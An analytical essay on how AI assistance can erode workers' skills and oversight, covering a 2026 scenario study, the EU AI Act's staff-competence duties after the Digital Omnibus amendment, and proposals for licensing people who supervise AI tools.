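In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) challenge the common view that AI is safer when it assists a worker than when it replaces one. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks, and it generated 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents did the tasks or helped with them. "Capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills or of their ability to oversee the agent, accounted for 21.3% of the scenarios. Of these, 97% arose where the agent assisted a worker and 3% where it replaced one.

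About four-fifths of the capability-erosion scenarios involved people who stopped questioning or independently judging an agent's work. The rest included losses of more specific skills. Most had "limited" severity, the second-lowest of four levels, because the damage built up slowly.

These are percentages of imagined risks, not observed events, so they cannot show that 21.3% of workplace harms involve lost skills, or that assistance causes 32 times as much skill loss as replacement. The model that wrote the scenarios also labelled their severity and whether the agent assisted or replaced the worker. Forty-five people in ten of the occupations rated a sample of the scenarios 4 out of 5 for plausibility on average, but a plausible scenario may still be rare.

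The 97% figure may also follow partly from the definitions. If an agent takes over a whole task, the scenario no longer includes a worker whose judgement could fade. But replacement can destroy skills too. If the hospital removed all its technicians, after a few years it might have nobody who could write a medicine list by hand. That loss would be the hospital's rather than any individual's, so a classification based on effects on workers could easily put it in another category.

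The scenarios are still useful as a list of things to look for, especially since incident databases rarely record gradual losses. They suggest that keeping a person involved is not enough to preserve that person's skills. Measuring staff skills before the tool is introduced and every few months afterward would show whether they decline as imagined.

### What European law requires of employers

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with staff competence. Article 4 covers AI literacy for AI systems generally. Article 26(2) is stricter but applies only to high-risk systems.

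Article 4 changed on 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. Osborne Clarke sets out the old and new wording:

| | Old Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
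| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition in the article | No duty to guarantee any specific level |
| Help from public bodies | None in this article | Support from the Commission and member states, practical examples, and recommendations from the AI Board |

Both versions cover staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf. Employers must consider these people's knowledge, experience and training, where they will use the system, and whom it will affect. The Act's definition of AI literacy also includes what affected people need to understand, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. The hospital therefore has a duty under Article 4 to its technicians but not to the patients who receive the lists, who have to rely on other rules.

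The main argument for the change is that an employer can provide a course but can't guarantee what each person learns from it. The Pakistani trial supports this, since doctors with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice. A small company had no clear way to tell whether an hour-long video made its staff "sufficiently" literate. The practical examples the Commission must now publish could help such a company more than a demanding but vague standard.

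However, the old article never required a guarantee, because "to their best extent" already protected employers who had made a serious effort. The new text drops the word "sufficient", which had given regulators a reason to ask whether the effort matched the risk. (The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still uses the phrase "sufficient level" in its summary.) White & Case says that businesses now face less risk if individual employees lack the necessary literacy. This may lead employers to spend less on training.

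The critics have the better argument about incentives, but restoring the old sentence would not achieve much on its own, because under either version an organisation can collect certificates without finding out whether its staff catch errors. The AI Board must set out common objectives in its recommendations. The weaker duty could lead to better training than the stronger one did if these objectives include testing staff on realistic mistakes, but it probably won't if they only suggest topics for a presentation.

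Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This covers more of what the technician needs than Article 4, which does not address authority. An employee trained as Article 4 requires could understand an AI system well and still have no power to reject its output. Article 26(2) complements Article 14, which requires providers to design systems that people can oversee.

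However, the duties in Article 26(2) do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them together with those in Article 14. Until December 2027, the only AI Act duty on an employer that uses AI to sort job applications is the softened one in Article 4, though data-protection, equality and employment law also apply.

If an employee secretly uses a free chatbot on her own phone to write a work report, her employer could argue that it never authorised the system and is therefore not its deployer. That argument would be weaker if managers knew about the chatbot and welcomed the faster reports. Employees who hide their use of AI are also unlikely to receive the training that Article 4 is meant to encourage.

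### Should people need a licence to supervise AI?

In medicine and aviation, outside bodies rather than employers decide what counts as "literacy". Doctors and pilots must show these bodies that they are competent before they can work unsupervised, and they can lose their licence. Airline pilots also qualify for particular types of aircraft and regularly use a simulator to practise handling failures they may never meet in flight.

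This approach would address several problems with AI training. An outside examiner does not rely on people's own estimates of their abilities, which Fernandes and colleagues found unreliable. A simulator can include many more errors than ordinary work does, and it shows trainees at once which ones they missed. A professional licence can also support a person's authority. A pharmacist who refuses to supply a dangerous combination of drugs can cite her professional duties, whereas a technician who delays a list may have only her own opinion to cite.

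But a general licence to use AI would make little sense. The same chatbot can draft a party invitation or a medicine list, which require very different knowledge. Software can also change much faster than aircraft, so a qualification based on one version's weaknesses could soon be out of date. The cost of a licence might also push more people from approved tools to unapproved ones.

Existing licences are no guarantee either. Many of the people who followed wrong advice in these experiments were qualified doctors, and the junior pilot in the British toolkit's story presumably had a licence too. The doctors' exams had tested their knowledge of medicine but not their ability to notice a chatbot's errors.

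A narrower qualification, covering one high-stakes tool and expiring when the provider makes a major change, would be more practical. The hospital could give each technician 30 drafts with known errors, including an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter. Someone outside the team that bought the tool would mark the results, so that nobody with a stake in the purchase decided who passed. Technicians who passed would need a written right to hold back any list until a pharmacist had looked at it.
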